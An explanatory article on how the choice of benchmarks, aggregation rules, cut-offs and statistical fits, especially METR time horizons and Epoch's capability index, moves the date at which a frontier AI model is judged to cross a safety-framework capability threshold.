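# How the choice of benchmarks changes the date at which an AI system is judged to cross a capability threshold

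## Capability thresholds, evaluation suites and crossing dates

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability, or rate of progress, at which an AI developer or regulator requires extra safeguards. Developers run a collection of tests to find out whether a model has reached one, so the date of a crossing depends on the tests as well as the model. In January 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, revised its collection of test tasks, most of which involve software. On the old tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, was the first model to succeed half the time at work that takes a skilled person three hours. On the new tasks, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the first was GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

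Developers set these thresholds in safety frameworks, documents that state in advance which abilities a developer would consider dangerous and what it would do about them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published one. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, frontier developers committed to setting thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) notes that newer laws, including the EU AI Act and California's SB-53, increasingly require such frameworks.

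### Levels and rates

Some thresholds name a level of ability. Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model counts as "High" in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that now stop attackers from working at scale. It might do so by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, or by automating the search for useful software flaws and their exploitation. OpenAI then owes three kinds of protection: tighter security controls, safeguards against misuse before it releases the model to outsiders, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. At the next level up, "Critical", OpenAI has to have safeguards in place while the model is still in development. (The wording belongs to version 2. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the document, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness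 Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.)

Other thresholds are defined by the rate of AI progress. Anthropic's April 2026 policy, which Anterola and colleagues reproduce, sets one at double the rate the company would expect if AI systems were not contributing significantly to AI research, or two years' worth of ordinary progress in one year. The threshold applies only if automated research is a plausible cause of the doubling. Google DeepMind has a vaguer threshold of the same type, which it ties to a fixed level of security.

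Level and rate thresholds require different evidence. In principle, one good test of one model can show whether a level threshold has been crossed. A rate threshold requires at least two models, their dates, and a baseline pace, which is itself estimated from older scores. A rate can also rise sharply with one release and fall with the next, which is presumably why OpenAI's own rate threshold for AI research requires the faster pace to last for several months.

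Thresholds based on a fixed score level and thresholds based on the pace of improvement respond differently to a change of tests. If a new set of tests adds five points to every model's score, models reach any fixed level earlier, but the pace of improvement doesn't change. If the new tests add points only to the most recent models, those models reach the level earlier and the pace also looks faster. So whether a suite is "too easy" or "too hard" depends on which threshold the developer has in mind.

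Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), practitioners at the security firm Pattern Labs, argue in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that a good threshold has three properties. It should be reasonably convenient to measure, there should be reason to think that a model which reaches it makes the feared harm more likely, and experts who look at the same results should agree on whether the model has crossed it. Gekker and colleagues call the last property crucial, and want developers to argue about the threshold while they design the test, before they have any results. Anthropic's rate threshold does badly on this last property, because two experts can accept the same measured pace and still dispute how much of it automation caused.

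### From a threshold in words to a date

OpenAI and Anthropic define their capability thresholds in words, so a computer cannot directly check whether a model has crossed one. Getting from a definition to a crossing date takes five steps, each of which involves a choice: selecting a proxy for the capability, selecting a suite of tests, setting a rule for combining their scores, setting a cut-off, and identifying the first model above it.

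The crossing date depends partly on choices made before anything is measured. Gekker and colleagues consider an official who must decide whether to allow a model's deployment and who worries about attacks on critical infrastructure. If the feared attackers are software developers employed at the plant, with no security training, then the ability that matters is moving from machine to machine inside the network. One possible threshold is a model that can write code to do this that standard security products would very probably miss. The threshold doesn't include scouting the target from outside, because insiders already know the plant. An official who feared outsiders would have included scouting, which would have led to a different threshold and probably a different date.

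The next element is the proxy, a measurable score that stands in for the capability named in the threshold. A proxy for moving through a network could be the share of simulated networks in which a model reaches a given machine. Good simulated networks are cheaper than real power stations, but the proxy is never perfect. If the simulations are easier than real networks, the score will cross the threshold before the model has the capability. If they leave out tools that a real attacker would have, the score may cross late.

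One proxy is rarely enough, so developers judge a capability with an evaluation suite, which is a set of benchmarks, tasks and trials used together. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report on common practice among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses "evaluation" to mean any structured test of what a model can do in some domain. A benchmark is a standardized evaluation whose results people can compare across models and over time. Developers can run benchmarks quickly, but other evaluations need people and take weeks. In some, experts probe the model for dangerous help. In others, one group of novices attempts a task with the model and a second group attempts it without. These slower tests usually give better evidence about the world outside the laboratory, but developers run them least often, so a crossing that only a slow test can reveal will go undetected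 until developers run that test.

Evaluators can combine the scores into one verdict in several ways. METR uses the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. It measures a task's length by estimating how long the task takes a human expert. For each model, METR fits a curve of the probability of success against task length and finds the length at which the curve passes through 50%. The same curve gives a shorter horizon at 80%, so the first model to exceed three hours at 80% will generally come later than the first to do so at 50%.

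METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a three-hour horizon does not mean a system can run unattended for three hours (on tasks it completes, it is typically several times faster than a person). The horizon also doesn't apply to every kind of three-hour job, because the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Even within the suite, the 50% success rate is an average over very uneven results. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The estimates also change. The figures behind the three-hour example date from January 2026, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a statistical mistake in the curve-fitting that METR corrected in March 2026.

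A capability index is another way to combine scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines results on many benchmarks into one number per model. Its method is similar to item response theory, a technique from educational testing that places test-takers and test items on one scale of ability and difficulty. The index can rank two models even if they were not tested on exactly the same benchmarks. Anthropic computes its own version, the AECI, from a different selection of benchmarks, and warns readers not to compare its numbers with the public ones. The selection affects the results because including a benchmark on which recent models happen to do well will tend to raise those models' index scores.

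Any suite can also become saturated, meaning that strong models score so near the ceiling that it no longer tells them apart. Anterola and colleagues give the example of a set of long written questions about the steps in making a biological weapon, which GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had all saturated. METR has the same problem with long tasks. Its revision raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228, but within a month METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged suite as "now nearly saturated". By May, METR was warning readers that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. An index saturates later because it still separates models as long as some of its benchmarks do.

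### Cut-offs, and who applies them

The cut-off is the score at which the developer treats the threshold as met, or possibly met. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance for its automated tests. When a model scores above one, the results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of internal OpenAI leaders, which can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, find that it has not, or ask for slower and deeper testing first. OpenAI says the determination "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This seems sensible by the standards of expert review, but it means that nobody outside OpenAI can work out the crossing date from the scores alone.

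Expert review of this kind is a reasonable guard against a faulty test, but two groups of reviewers given the same scores could settle on different crossing dates.

Many cut-offs can show that a model is below a threshold but not that it has crossed it. Tests used this way are called rule-out evaluations. If experts think that novices can't make a weapon because they lack laboratory skill, and a model can't help them with laboratory work, the developer has good grounds for saying that the model is safe in this respect. A high score removes those grounds but doesn't prove that the model could help anyone finish a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum describes two usual responses to a high score, which are to apply precautionary safeguards or to simulate the threat more fully. Anterola and colleagues list Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) as an example of the first. Anthropic could not rule out that the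 model had reached the company's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, so it treated the threshold as crossed. A crossing date of this kind records when the developer could no longer rule out the capability, which the model may have gained later or not at all.

The crossing date also depends on which models have been tested, since only a tested model can be identified as the first over the cut-off. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models on the new tasks, and in the spring of 2026 it had no published time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Results also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and keeps it working step by step, because a better scaffold can reveal ability that a worse one leaves hidden. For this reason, OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

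### Three dates for one crossing

The crossing date is the date from which a threshold is judged to have been met, given the evidence in use. By convention, this is usually the release date of the first model that meets the threshold. The release date can differ from the day the ability first existed inside the laboratory, the day a test could first have shown it, and the day the developer declared it.

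OpenAI's model Astra shows how the date a model gains a capability can differ from the date its developer declares the threshold met. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that tests over the preceding few days, together with expert assessments, had left the company unable to rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had not yet classified the model. On September 1, 25 days after that first public warning and after more tests, its *Path to Astra* (2026) declared the threshold met. OpenAI released the model two days later (*Safety overview*, 2026). If the model tested in early August was much the same as the one declared Critical, it had the ability before the warning, though the exact date can't be determined from the announcements.

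OpenAI introduced safeguards before declaring that Astra had crossed the threshold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that by August 10 OpenAI had paused work on Astra that fell short of its stricter security rules. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described only "preliminary evidence". By then the company had also paused two weeks of training, partly because of a separate security incident. The threshold therefore probably began to matter in practice in early August.

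Outside testers add further delay. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a measurement. It added Claude Opus 4.5 to its public list 25 days after release, Claude Opus 4.6 after 15 days, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview 31 days after Anthropic published that model's system card, the document that reports its test results. Revisions make the delay much longer. METR's new tasks put GPT-5 over three hours as of August 2025, but METR didn't publish that result until January 29, 2026. The revision moved the crossing date more than three months earlier, but nobody could have acted on that date at the time.

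Which date matters depends on the danger. A model that is stolen or misbehaves inside the company can do harm as soon as it has the capability, but customers can misuse it only after release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* therefore treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with separate protections. To measure the pace of progress, Anterola and colleagues would prefer the date a model became available internally, but they use the release date because developers do not always publish the earlier one. They acknowledge that a company could hold a model back to avoid crossing a threshold, in which case outside auditors might have to examine its capabilities before release.

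## How a change in scores becomes a change in date

If the best models' scores rise at a steady pace, dividing a difference in score by that pace gives the corresponding difference in time. A developer can therefore estimate, before any model reaches the threshold, how far a change of tests will move the crossing date. The calculation differs between an index such as the ECI, where the best scores rise by a roughly constant number of points a year, and time horizons, which double at roughly constant intervals.

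### A linear trend

Suppose the frontier score is $C_0$ on date $t_0$, rises by $r$ points a year, and has to reach $C^*$ to meet the threshold. The trend gets there on the date

$$t^* = t_0 + \frac{C^* - C_0}{r}$$

If the threshold is 10 points above the current frontier score and scores rise by 14 points a year, about the recent pace of the ECI, the crossing is 10/14 of a year away, or 261 days. If a change of tests adds one point to the current score but does not change the pace, the crossing comes 26 days sooner. If instead the pace is 10% higher, at 15.4 points a year, the crossing comes 24 days sooner.

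At this distance, a one-point error in the level and a 10% error in the slope matter about equally. At other distances they don't, as differentiating the formula shows:

$$\frac{\partial t^*}{\partial C_0} = -\frac{1}{r} \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial t^*}{\partial r} = -\frac{C^* - C_0}{r^2}$$

The distance to the threshold, $C^* - C_0$, appears only in the expression for the slope. One extra point is worth 26 days whether the threshold is 2 points away or 30. A slope error builds up every day until the crossing, so a 10% steeper slope saves 5 days at 2 points and 71 days at 30. (It cuts any wait by one eleventh. A slope 10% shallower lengthens the wait by a ninth, so the effect is slightly lopsided.)

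Forecasters estimate $C_0$ and $r$ together by fitting a line through the scores of past record-holders. A line that is too steep tends to pivot around the middle of the data, so it is also too high at the latest date, and both errors make the predicted crossing earlier. In Epoch AI's fit to the ECI, from data of September 2026, the 90% range for the next record-setting model is about 6 points wide in mid-2025, near the middle of the data. It is 8 points wide in June 2026, where the fitted data end, and 10 points wide by January 2027. At 14 points a year, 10 points is nearly nine months of progress. The newest models' scores are also rather uncertain, which probably explains some of the widening.

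### An exponential trend

If the frontier time horizon is $H_0$ on date $t_0$ and doubles every $D$ days, it reaches a cut-off $H^*$ on the date

$$t^* = t_0 + D \,\log_2\!\left(\frac{H^*}{H_0}\right)$$

The logarithm is the number of doublings left before the horizon reaches the threshold. The linear formula applies with the logarithm of the horizon as the score, because that logarithm rises in a straight line when the horizon doubles at a steady rate. Epoch AI takes logarithms of METR's horizons for the same reason when it looks for changes in the pace of progress.

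If a new suite gives every model a horizon $q$ times as long as the old one did, and the cut-off in hours stays the same, the crossing comes $D \times \log_2(q)$ days earlier, or later if $q$ is below 1. For a given $D$, the shift depends only on this ratio, so remeasuring a one-hour horizon as two hours moves the date as far as remeasuring an eight-hour horizon as sixteen.

The doubling time determines how many days each ratio corresponds to. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and found a doubling time of 207 days for models from 2019 to early 2025. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) fitted METR's later data and got a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023. The shifts below are illustrative.

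| Every horizon becomes longer by a factor of | Crossing moves earlier, 129-day doubling | Crossing moves earlier, 207-day doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 34 days | 54 days |
| 2 | 129 days | 207 days |
| 5 | 300 days | 481 days |
| 10 | 429 days | 688 days |

Even on the slower trend, a tenfold measurement error shifts the date by less than two years. Kwa and colleagues relied on this when they predicted that, even if their measurements were off by a factor of 10, agents would be able to handle many software tasks that take people days or weeks in under a decade.

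Some ratios are large, however. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were 4 to 6 times shorter than at 50%, so requiring 80% success delays a crossing by 414 to 535 days at their doubling time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) makes the same calculation with round numbers and gets 14 months, or two doublings of seven months each.

The choice of whose working time defines a task's length can matter even more. On a small set of fixes to METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. An eight-hour threshold is therefore much harder to reach if it is measured in maintainers' time instead of contractors' time. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 207 days, they would reach it roughly 16 to 28 months later.

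Statistical uncertainty converts into days in the same way. METR's upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 4.4 times its best estimate on the old tasks and 2.3 times on the new ones. If time horizons double every 129 days, a true horizon at the upper bound would put the model 276 days ahead of the best estimate on the old tasks and 155 days ahead on the new ones.

Much of this uncertainty is common to all models. If the tasks in a suite are easy for their length, every model's horizon comes out too long, which is why Kwa and colleagues trusted their slope more than any single model's horizon. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves near and distant crossings by the same number of days.

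Errors in slope again shift the date more for distant thresholds. Using a fit to data since 2023, Malo and colleagues projected that the horizon would reach a 40-hour work-week around December 2026 and a 167-hour work-month around September 2027. Their slower fit, which starts in 2019, gave November 2027 and November 2028. The gap between the fits grows from 11 months to 14 over about two doublings, but most of it exists before the extrapolation starts. Working backwards from those dates, the slower fit puts the frontier horizon in April 2026 at about four hours and the faster fit puts it at about eleven. The longest horizon measured that month was 17.4 hours, which is beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks. Choosing between these fits therefore means choosing a starting level as well as a slope, and the level matters more for near thresholds.

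### Crossings fall on release days

The formulas give a date on a smooth trend, but actual frontier scores stay flat between releases and then jump. A small change in scores therefore either leaves the observed crossing date unchanged or moves it by at least one interval between releases.

In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, OpenAI's o1 was the first model to reach an illustrative cut-off of 137 points on the ECI, on December 17, 2024. Because o1 scored 142.67, every cut-off from 136.7 to 142.6 has the same crossing date, although the smooth trend would spread those cut-offs over five months. Raising the cut-off from 142.6 to 142.7 delays the crossing by 104 days, to March 31, 2025, when Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro appears in the table. On the trend, the same tenth of a point would add less than three days. The 90% interval for o1's score ran from 140.9 to 143.7, so we can't tell from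 the score whether o1 belonged above or below 142.7.

If every cut-off between the scores of o1-mini (September 2024) and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) is equally likely, adding one point to every model's score in Epoch AI's table leaves the crossing date unchanged in about 59% of cases. In the remaining cases, the date comes forward by 59 days on average. The mean over all cases is 24 days, close to the 26 days from the formula, although the formula is wrong in almost every individual case.

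Frequent releases reduce the problem. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, but Epoch AI counted 17 further leaders up to June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. But a safety framework applies to one developer's models, which come out less often than new leaders across the industry. If Anthropic had set a threshold of 150 points on the public index, Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 149.97 in the September table, would have just missed it. The first Anthropic model to cross it would have been Claude Opus 4.6, released 73 days later.

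Refitting an index can sharply change a crossing date without any new test of the model. In an earlier version of the ECI, Epoch AI scored GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.29 and Claude Fable 5 at 161.00, so neither would have met a cut-off of 161.5. By September their scores were 161.71 and 162.48. A rise of 0.42 points for GPT-5.5 Pro was enough to make its release date, April 23, 2026, the crossing date for 161.5.

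### Any one, all, or the middle

When a developer uses several benchmarks, each has its own crossing date, and the developer needs a rule for combining them into one date. In an illustrative suite of four benchmarks, models first pass the cut-offs in months 0, 4, 9 and 15. The developer then adds a fifth benchmark, either a hard one that models first pass in month 24 or an easy one that a model first passed in month −3.

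| Rule | Original four | Add the month-24 benchmark | Add the month −3 benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one passes | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| All must pass | 15 | 24 | 15 |
| Median of the dates | 6.5 | 9 | 4 |
| Average of the dates | 7 | 10.4 | 5 |

If passing any one benchmark is enough, the crossing date is the earliest on the list, so adding a benchmark can only make it earlier or leave it unchanged. If models must pass all the benchmarks, the crossing date is the latest on the list, and an addition can only delay it or leave it unchanged. A median or average can move either way, depending on whether the new benchmark's date is early or late.

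A median also needs care, because it can fall on a date when no benchmark was passed. Here it is month 6.5, the midpoint between the second and third dates. A developer who acts when at least half the benchmarks have been passed would act in month 4, while one who waits for more than half would act five months later, in month 9, even though the suite is the same.

If a rule requires a fixed number of passes, such as two, adding benchmarks gives a system more ways to reach that number, which can only move the crossing date earlier or leave it unchanged. If the rule instead allows a fixed number of failures, as in "all but one", the number of passes required grows with the suite, so the date can only move later or stay the same.

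Developers average benchmark scores more often than they average crossing dates. Suppose a model averages 58% on four benchmarks and the cut-off is 60%. With its performance on those four unchanged, adding a fifth benchmark on which it scores 80% would raise the average to 62.4%, above the cut-off, while adding one on which it scores 20% would lower it to 50.4%.

OpenAI's definition of "High" cyber ability joins its two conditions with "or", so adding a third alternative could make the crossing earlier but not later. Anterola and colleagues use the same logic to model attacks. An attacker who needs only one way in, by phishing or through a software flaw, gets in with probability $1-(1-p_{\text{phish}})(1-p_{\text{flaw}})$. With illustrative chances of 30% and 20%, this is 44%, and a third route with a 10% chance raises it to 50%. If the attacker must instead complete every phase of an attack,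 the probability of success is the product of the phases' probabilities. If each phase has an 80% chance, an attack with three phases succeeds 51% of the time, and one with four phases succeeds 41% of the time.

If each benchmark has a 5% chance of passing a model that lacks the ability, and the errors are independent, four benchmarks produce at least one false pass 19% of the time and five produce one 23% of the time. If passing any one benchmark counts as crossing the threshold, a bigger suite therefore catches dangerous models sooner but also raises more false alarms. If a model must pass all the benchmarks, each extra one is another chance to miss a real ability, and a developer could easily postpone a crossing by adding a very hard one. Under the "any one" rule, the developer would instead have to drop the benchmark that models are about to pass, which outsiders would probably notice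 more easily.

### Restating the cut-off

A developer who changes the suite usually has to change the cut-off too. If the cut-off is a percentage, such as 60% correct, harder questions lower the score for the same ability. A cut-off in hours also depends on the suite, but this is easier to overlook because hours look like an absolute unit. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes the time horizon as a precise measure of capability that is linked to the suite of tasks, and METR calls its own trend "somewhat sensitive to task composition".

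When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from open-source software projects, they found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own tasks. They suspected that the difference came from the benchmark's time estimates, which were too short for the easiest problems and so made weak models look weaker than they were. At these rates, an illustrative rise in time horizon from one hour to eight, which is three doublings, would take about 210 days on SWE-bench Verified and 429 days on their own tasks.

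When the new suite lengthens every horizon by the same factor, the developer can multiply the cut-off by that factor. With an illustrative factor of 1.4, a three-hour cut-off on the old suite becomes 4.2 hours on the new one. If the developer keeps the cut-off at three hours, the smooth crossing date comes 63 days earlier, assuming a 129-day doubling time. If strong models gain proportionally more than weak ones, no single factor fits every model, and the developer has to work out the conversion from models that score close to the cut-off.

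## Measurement close to a suite's ceiling

A difference in score converts reliably into days only while scores rise in step with ability. Near a benchmark's ceiling, a large gain in ability adds little to the score, so two models a few points apart can be months apart in ability. The time horizon has a related problem. As models improve, they fail fewer tasks, and the estimate comes to depend on a handful of results.

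### A benchmark as a sensor

A benchmark separates models best in the middle of its range, where scores rise quickly with ability. It separates them poorly near its ceiling and also near its floor, where weak and very weak models both fail almost every question.

The ECI assumes an S-shaped curve of this kind for each benchmark. If a model has ability $C$, its expected score is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(C-d)}}$$

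Here $d$ is the benchmark's difficulty, the ability at which a model scores 50%, and $k$ is the slope of the curve. A large $k$ means that the benchmark covers only a narrow range of ability. Real scores scatter around the curve, and dividing the typical scatter $s$ by the steepness of the curve gives the uncertainty in ability:

$$\Delta C \approx \frac{s}{k\,p(1-p)}$$

The same scatter leaves ability about five times as uncertain at a score of 95% as at 50%, because $p(1-p)$ is 0.0475 at 95% and 0.25 at 50%.

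The slope and scatter estimated from Epoch AI's public data imply an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75 for a model that scores 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 176 ± 4 for one that scores 95%. If the frontier rises by 14 ECI points a year, the estimated date of crossing a threshold is uncertain by 20 days in either direction at a score of 50% and by 104 days at 95%.

The same two readings give a slope of about 0.2 for this benchmark, which is enough to calculate how much progress an extra percentage point represents.

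| Rise in score | Rise in implied ECI | Time at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 51% | 0.2 points | 5 days |
| 80% to 81% | 0.3 points | 8 days |
| 90% to 91% | 0.6 points | 15 days |
| 95% to 96% | 1.1 points | 30 days |
| 98% to 99% | 3.4 points | 90 days |

These figures are rough, because the calculation assumes equal scatter at every score, while real scores scatter less near the top. If all the scatter came from luck on individual questions, the uncertainty at a score of 95% would be about 1.7 points, or 45 days. That is still more than twice the uncertainty at 50%.

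A designer with a fixed number of questions has to trade precision against range. A thousand questions of similar difficulty measure ability precisely near that difficulty, but they saturate quickly once systems improve beyond it. Spreading the same thousand over a wide range makes the benchmark last longer, but leaves fewer questions at each level, so every measurement is noisier.

Curves that combine many benchmarks can fail in the same way. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used 37 benchmarks to estimate how long a task OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, whereas GPT-5.5 had saturated four, so the S-shaped curve fitted less well.

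### METR's statistical model

METR's curve has the same shape, but the length of a task in human working time takes the place of a benchmark's difficulty. In its March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, METR gives the probability that an AI model succeeds on a task of length $t$ as

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

METR estimates two numbers for each AI model, $h$ and $\beta$. When a task's length equals $h$, the expression inside $\sigma$ is zero and the probability of success is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer.

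Solving the equation for $t$ gives the horizon at any other success rate $p$:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At 80%, the bracket equals one quarter, so with $\beta = 1$ the 80% horizon would be a quarter of the 50% horizon. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes and a 50% horizon of almost 12 hours. This ratio of about ten corresponds to a $\beta$ of 0.6, which gives a shallow curve.

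To find $h$ and $\beta$, METR runs the model several times on each task, typically eight, and chooses the values that maximize the weighted log-likelihood

$$\sum_t w_t\big[S_t \log p_t + (1-S_t)\log(1-p_t)\big]$$

$S_t$ is the share of attempts that succeeded on task $t$, and $p_t$ is the share that the curve predicts. The weight $w_t$ is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the same family, since METR's 228 tasks fall into about 80 families of similar tasks. A task in a family of 16 gets a quarter of the weight of a task that is alone in its family, and the 16 together count as much as four unrelated tasks. METR fits each AI model separately, so the results of weaker models don't help constrain the curve of a model near the ceiling.

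METR calculates its intervals with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data many times. In each round, METR draws task families at random, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks. It then recomputes the weights and fits the curve again. The spread of the resulting horizons gives the interval.

The interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. If horizons double every 129 days, that range covers 480 days of progress. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein describing the measurement as "extremely noisy."

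The interval extends much further upwards than downwards, probably because Opus 4.6 could reliably do all but about a dozen of the tasks. If a bootstrap sample leaves out most of that dozen, little data remains to show where the model's ability ends, and the fitted horizon becomes very long. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Lee points out that the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artefact.

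### How failures on short tasks raise the estimate

The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them, and these failures have a large effect on the fit. If the tasks have equal weights, a failure on a task where the curve predicted 99.9% success lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9 units, about ten times as much as the 0.7 units for a failure on a task with even odds.

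Failures on trivial tasks can lengthen a model's 50% horizon. A shallower curve fits these failures better because it predicts less success on short tasks. It also predicts more success on very long tasks, where METR has few results to test the prediction, since none of its tasks takes a person more than 30 hours. The curve then falls to 80% success at a shorter task length and to 50% at a longer one.

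To see how much this mattered, METR altered Opus 4.6's results to show success on every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. This improved the results but lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. Only Opus 4.6 showed a substantial fall at 50%, probably because it was closest to the suite's ceiling. A model that failed fewer short tasks could therefore cross a 50% threshold later than a less reliable one with the same results on long tasks.

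METR's software also made the curves too shallow until March 3, 2026, because it subtracted a penalty for steep slopes, proportional to $\beta^2$, from the log-likelihood. This shortened the 50% horizons of weak models and lengthened those of strong ones. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, equivalent to about 42 days of progress at a 129-day doubling time.

METR also assumes that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, which may be wrong. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, fits a flexible curve to the same 228 tasks and finds that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model could therefore cross every cut-off in that range with a small improvement. Going from 30 minutes to five hours takes a much larger improvement than going from 3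 minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases. The straight line fits fairly well above 30 minutes, so this error affects thresholds of several hours less.

METR tried eleven alternatives to its standard curve. One capped predicted success at 99.5% to allow for occasional failures on easy tasks. Others used curves with thicker tails, or moving averages that assume no formula. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods gave estimates that differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success, equivalent to 75 days, and by a factor of 2 at 80%.

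When METR left out one task family at a time and predicted the missing results, the alternative that predicted best gave all AI models the same slope. Nguyen and Fithian also found that a common slope was more accurate than METR's separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. This is a good reason to prefer a common slope near the ceiling, where a single model has too few results to determine its own.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and an eight-hour line

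If a developer had set a threshold at a 50% time horizon of eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 would have been well past it on METR's standard fit. Some other defensible analyses of the same test results also put the model above the threshold, while others put it below.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon | Over eight hours? | Progress separating it from the standard fit |
|---|---|---|---|
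| Standard fit | 11 h 59 min | Yes | 0 days |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as solved | about 9 h | Yes | 53 days |
| Same slope for all AI models | about 8 h 20 min | Yes | 68 days |
| Adjusted for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min | No | 84 days |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | No | 95 days |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min | No | 151 days |

The last column assumes a doubling time of 129 days. The common-slope figure comes from METR's noise-adjusted result for that method, 7 hours 51 minutes, which METR gives as a 6% reduction. The row for short tasks describes a hypothetical model, since Opus 4.6 failed some of them, but it shows how much of the headline figure came from those failures.

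The most surprising result came from restricting the suite to private tasks. METR had published 34 of its 228 tasks, and dropping them changed most models' 50% horizons by no more than 5 to 10% but cut Opus 4.6's by 40%. Almost all of that drop came from removing RE-Bench, a set of five public machine-learning research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had success rates of 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on three of those four and 86% of the time on the other.

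Five tasks could have this much influence because few others were hard enough to show Opus 4.6's limit. The family weights probably increased the effect. Based on METR's task names, each RE-Bench task appears to be its own family. If so, each has full weight, whereas a task in a large family counts for much less.

Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. The public tasks reward optimization, such as making a program run faster, and Opus 4.6 seems to be unusually good at that. If so, the private-only figure measures the same model on a suite with less optimization in it, rather than correcting a contaminated result. A developer would then need to decide how much optimization skill the threshold should cover.

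### Noise in the human times

METR times skilled people on most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks have no valid measurement, so METR relies on an expert's estimate for those. By METR's analysis, 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of the true length, and 80% of experts' estimates fall within a factor of 4.

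Random errors of this size don't cancel out, because the tasks with the longest recorded times tend to be ones whose times came out too long by chance. A model that completes them gets credit for longer tasks than it did, which raises the 50% horizon of models near the suite's ceiling.

METR estimated the effect by adding more noise to the human times. It created 200 noisier versions at each of several noise levels, refitted the curve to each version, and measured how the horizon changed. It then extrapolated backwards to the horizon it would expect with no noise. Adding as much noise as the data already contained lengthened Opus 4.6's horizon by more than half on average, which is why the noise-adjusted horizon is 36% shorter. But in some versions the extra noise had no effect, and in others it more than doubled the horizon. METR can't rule out a correction anywhere from zero to 60%. In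 a cruder check, METR treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which reduced recent models' horizons by only 10 to 15%.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) later found an error in the opposite direction by including people's failed attempts as well as their successful ones. This lengthened horizons by 28 to 47%, equivalent to 46 to 72 days, presumably because tasks on which people often fail are harder than the times from successful attempts suggest. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, equivalent to 155 days.

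Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version ErnestScribbler tried, as expected for errors that affect old and new models alike. However, if METR tended to give its harder tasks to more skilled people, that could distort doubling times too. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

METR concludes that reasonable choices of analysis mostly lower recent 50% horizons but leave them inside the published intervals. It considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty, often a factor of 2 in each direction, which is equivalent to 129 days each way. The intervals already reflect the choice of tasks but not the noise in human times. Including that noise widens them by 14% in ErnestScribbler's analysis.

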